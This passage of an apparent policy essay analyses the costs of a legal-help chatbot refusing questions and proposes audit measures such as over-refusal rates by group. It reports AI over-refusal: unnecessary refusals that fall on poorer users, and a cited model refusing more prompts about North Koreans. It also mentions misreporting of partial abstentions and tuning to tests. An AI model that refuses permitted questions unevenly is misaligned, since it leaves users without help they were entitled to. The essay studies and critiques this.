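The main objection is that the rule would raise prices. The $90,000 comes to $90 for each of the 1,000 questions. If the provider passed on the full amount, a group A user's average cost per question would rise from $195 to $210, while a group B user's would fall from $880 to $170. In effect, people who could afford a lawyer would subsidize those who couldn't. But someone with no money can't pay $90 in advance to avoid a larger loss later. The Colorado outline argues for free access because paid tiers would reproduce the inequality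 of the legal market. The money would then have to come from another source, such as a court, a legal aid funder or the provider's other customers.

A provider might also respond to such a rule by closing the service. If the chatbot refused all 1,000 questions, users would be $228,000 worse off than under the single threshold, and group B would bear $144,000 of that loss. A rule that led to closure would therefore do more harm than the unequal refusals it was meant to fix.

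A smaller obligation would reduce that risk. Paying only for group B's 100 abstentions would cost $30,000. A provider with half that budget could answer 150 of group B's questions and send the 50 it was least sure about to a lawyer. Errors in the 150 answers would cost group B's users $56,000, compared with a total of $136,000 under equal coverage and $176,000 under one threshold. The provider would need a way to decide who qualified for free help, but only people who wanted it would have to discuss their finances.

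All of these figures hold only if a lawyer is available for $300 and can help before the deadline. If a provider sent more people to legal aid without paying for more staff, it would shift the shortage to other people in the queue. A deferral should count only when a human has accepted the question and dealt with it in time.

### What a provider would publish

Outsiders can't tell from a provider's written policy which rule it follows, or how well. To find out, they would need at least four measures, each broken down by legal topic and user group. The table applies these measures to group B under the single threshold.

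| Measure | How to calculate it | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions answered ÷ questions asked | 50% |
| Selective risk | Wrong answers ÷ answers given | 4% |
| Over-refusal | Declined questions the system would have answered properly ÷ questions declined | At least 40% |
| Completed referrals | People a human helped in time ÷ people the system declined to answer | 0% |

To measure over-refusal, the provider would have to make the system answer a sample of the questions it had declined and pay lawyers to grade its answers. In the example, 40 of the 50 extra answers were correct, so at least 40 of the original 100 refusals were unnecessary.

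This measure could also expose a provider that uses uncertainty as an excuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution might deliberately abstain on people it prefers not to serve and blame the system's uncertainty. If a provider said it was unsure about mobile home law, but the answers it withheld were right as often as the ones it gave, its explanation would be hard to believe.

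The provider should publish the number of cases as well as the percentages. Both groups in the example have an error rate of 4%, but that rate comes from 600 answers for group A and only 100 for group B. The upper confidence bound is under 6% for group A and about 9% for group B, so the system might not be equally accurate for both.

Ravikumar recommends comparing groups on equally difficult questions and reporting accuracy alongside abstention. A higher abstention rate is reasonable if the system is less capable on a group's questions, but not if it declines one group more often when the questions are equally hard. Ravikumar also recommends publishing results for a range of error costs. A legal aid organization could use these results to check whether a chatbot is worth using for people without a lawyer.

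How an auditor counts refusals can change the result. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or applying for housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 refused any. In one set of prompts, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the other set, it refused 58 and 33, respectively.

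Many audits for bias discard refusals before they score the answers, so they would miss this difference. Even with refusals included, none of the seven scoring tools the researchers tried detected the gap. The tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones mostly scored a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the model look fairer to North Koreans. The researchers' original search for phrases such as "I can't" also missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe, which reduced the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

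Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the quality of the answers it gets. They would also put answers that begin with a disclaimer in a separate category. In one set of prompts, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began by mentioning that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. A legal chatbot's report would need a similar category for partial abstentions. Otherwise, the provider could count a reply that gave the deadline but declined to predict the outcome as either a full answer or a refusal, depending on which made the provider look better.

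Even when a system answers everyone, the quality of its answers still matters. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* describes how one user might be told directly to take the lead on visible projects, while another is told only to consider more responsibility if appropriate. A tenant who is told to "consider" responding to a summons may not realize the deadline is fixed.

The Colorado outline would have providers publish performance figures by race, language, income, housing type and immigration status, including whether users got better results in court. It also proposes regular reports on error rates, correction times, audit findings and the tool's limitations. Independent legal and technical reviewers would check accuracy before major updates.

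These proposals conflict with the outline's position on privacy, since a chatbot that collects as little as possible won't know most users' race or immigration status. Auditors could partly solve this with the kind of rewritten questions suggested earlier. They could also survey volunteers to learn how the chatbot handled real people's incomplete stories. For small groups, the provider might have to combine several months of data so that nobody could identify a particular tenant.

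Reporting also costs money, which would burden a legal aid group more than a large technology company. Courts or funders could reduce that cost by maintaining one set of test questions, with answers marked by lawyers, for every provider to use. They would need to keep some questions secret so that providers couldn't tune their systems to the test.
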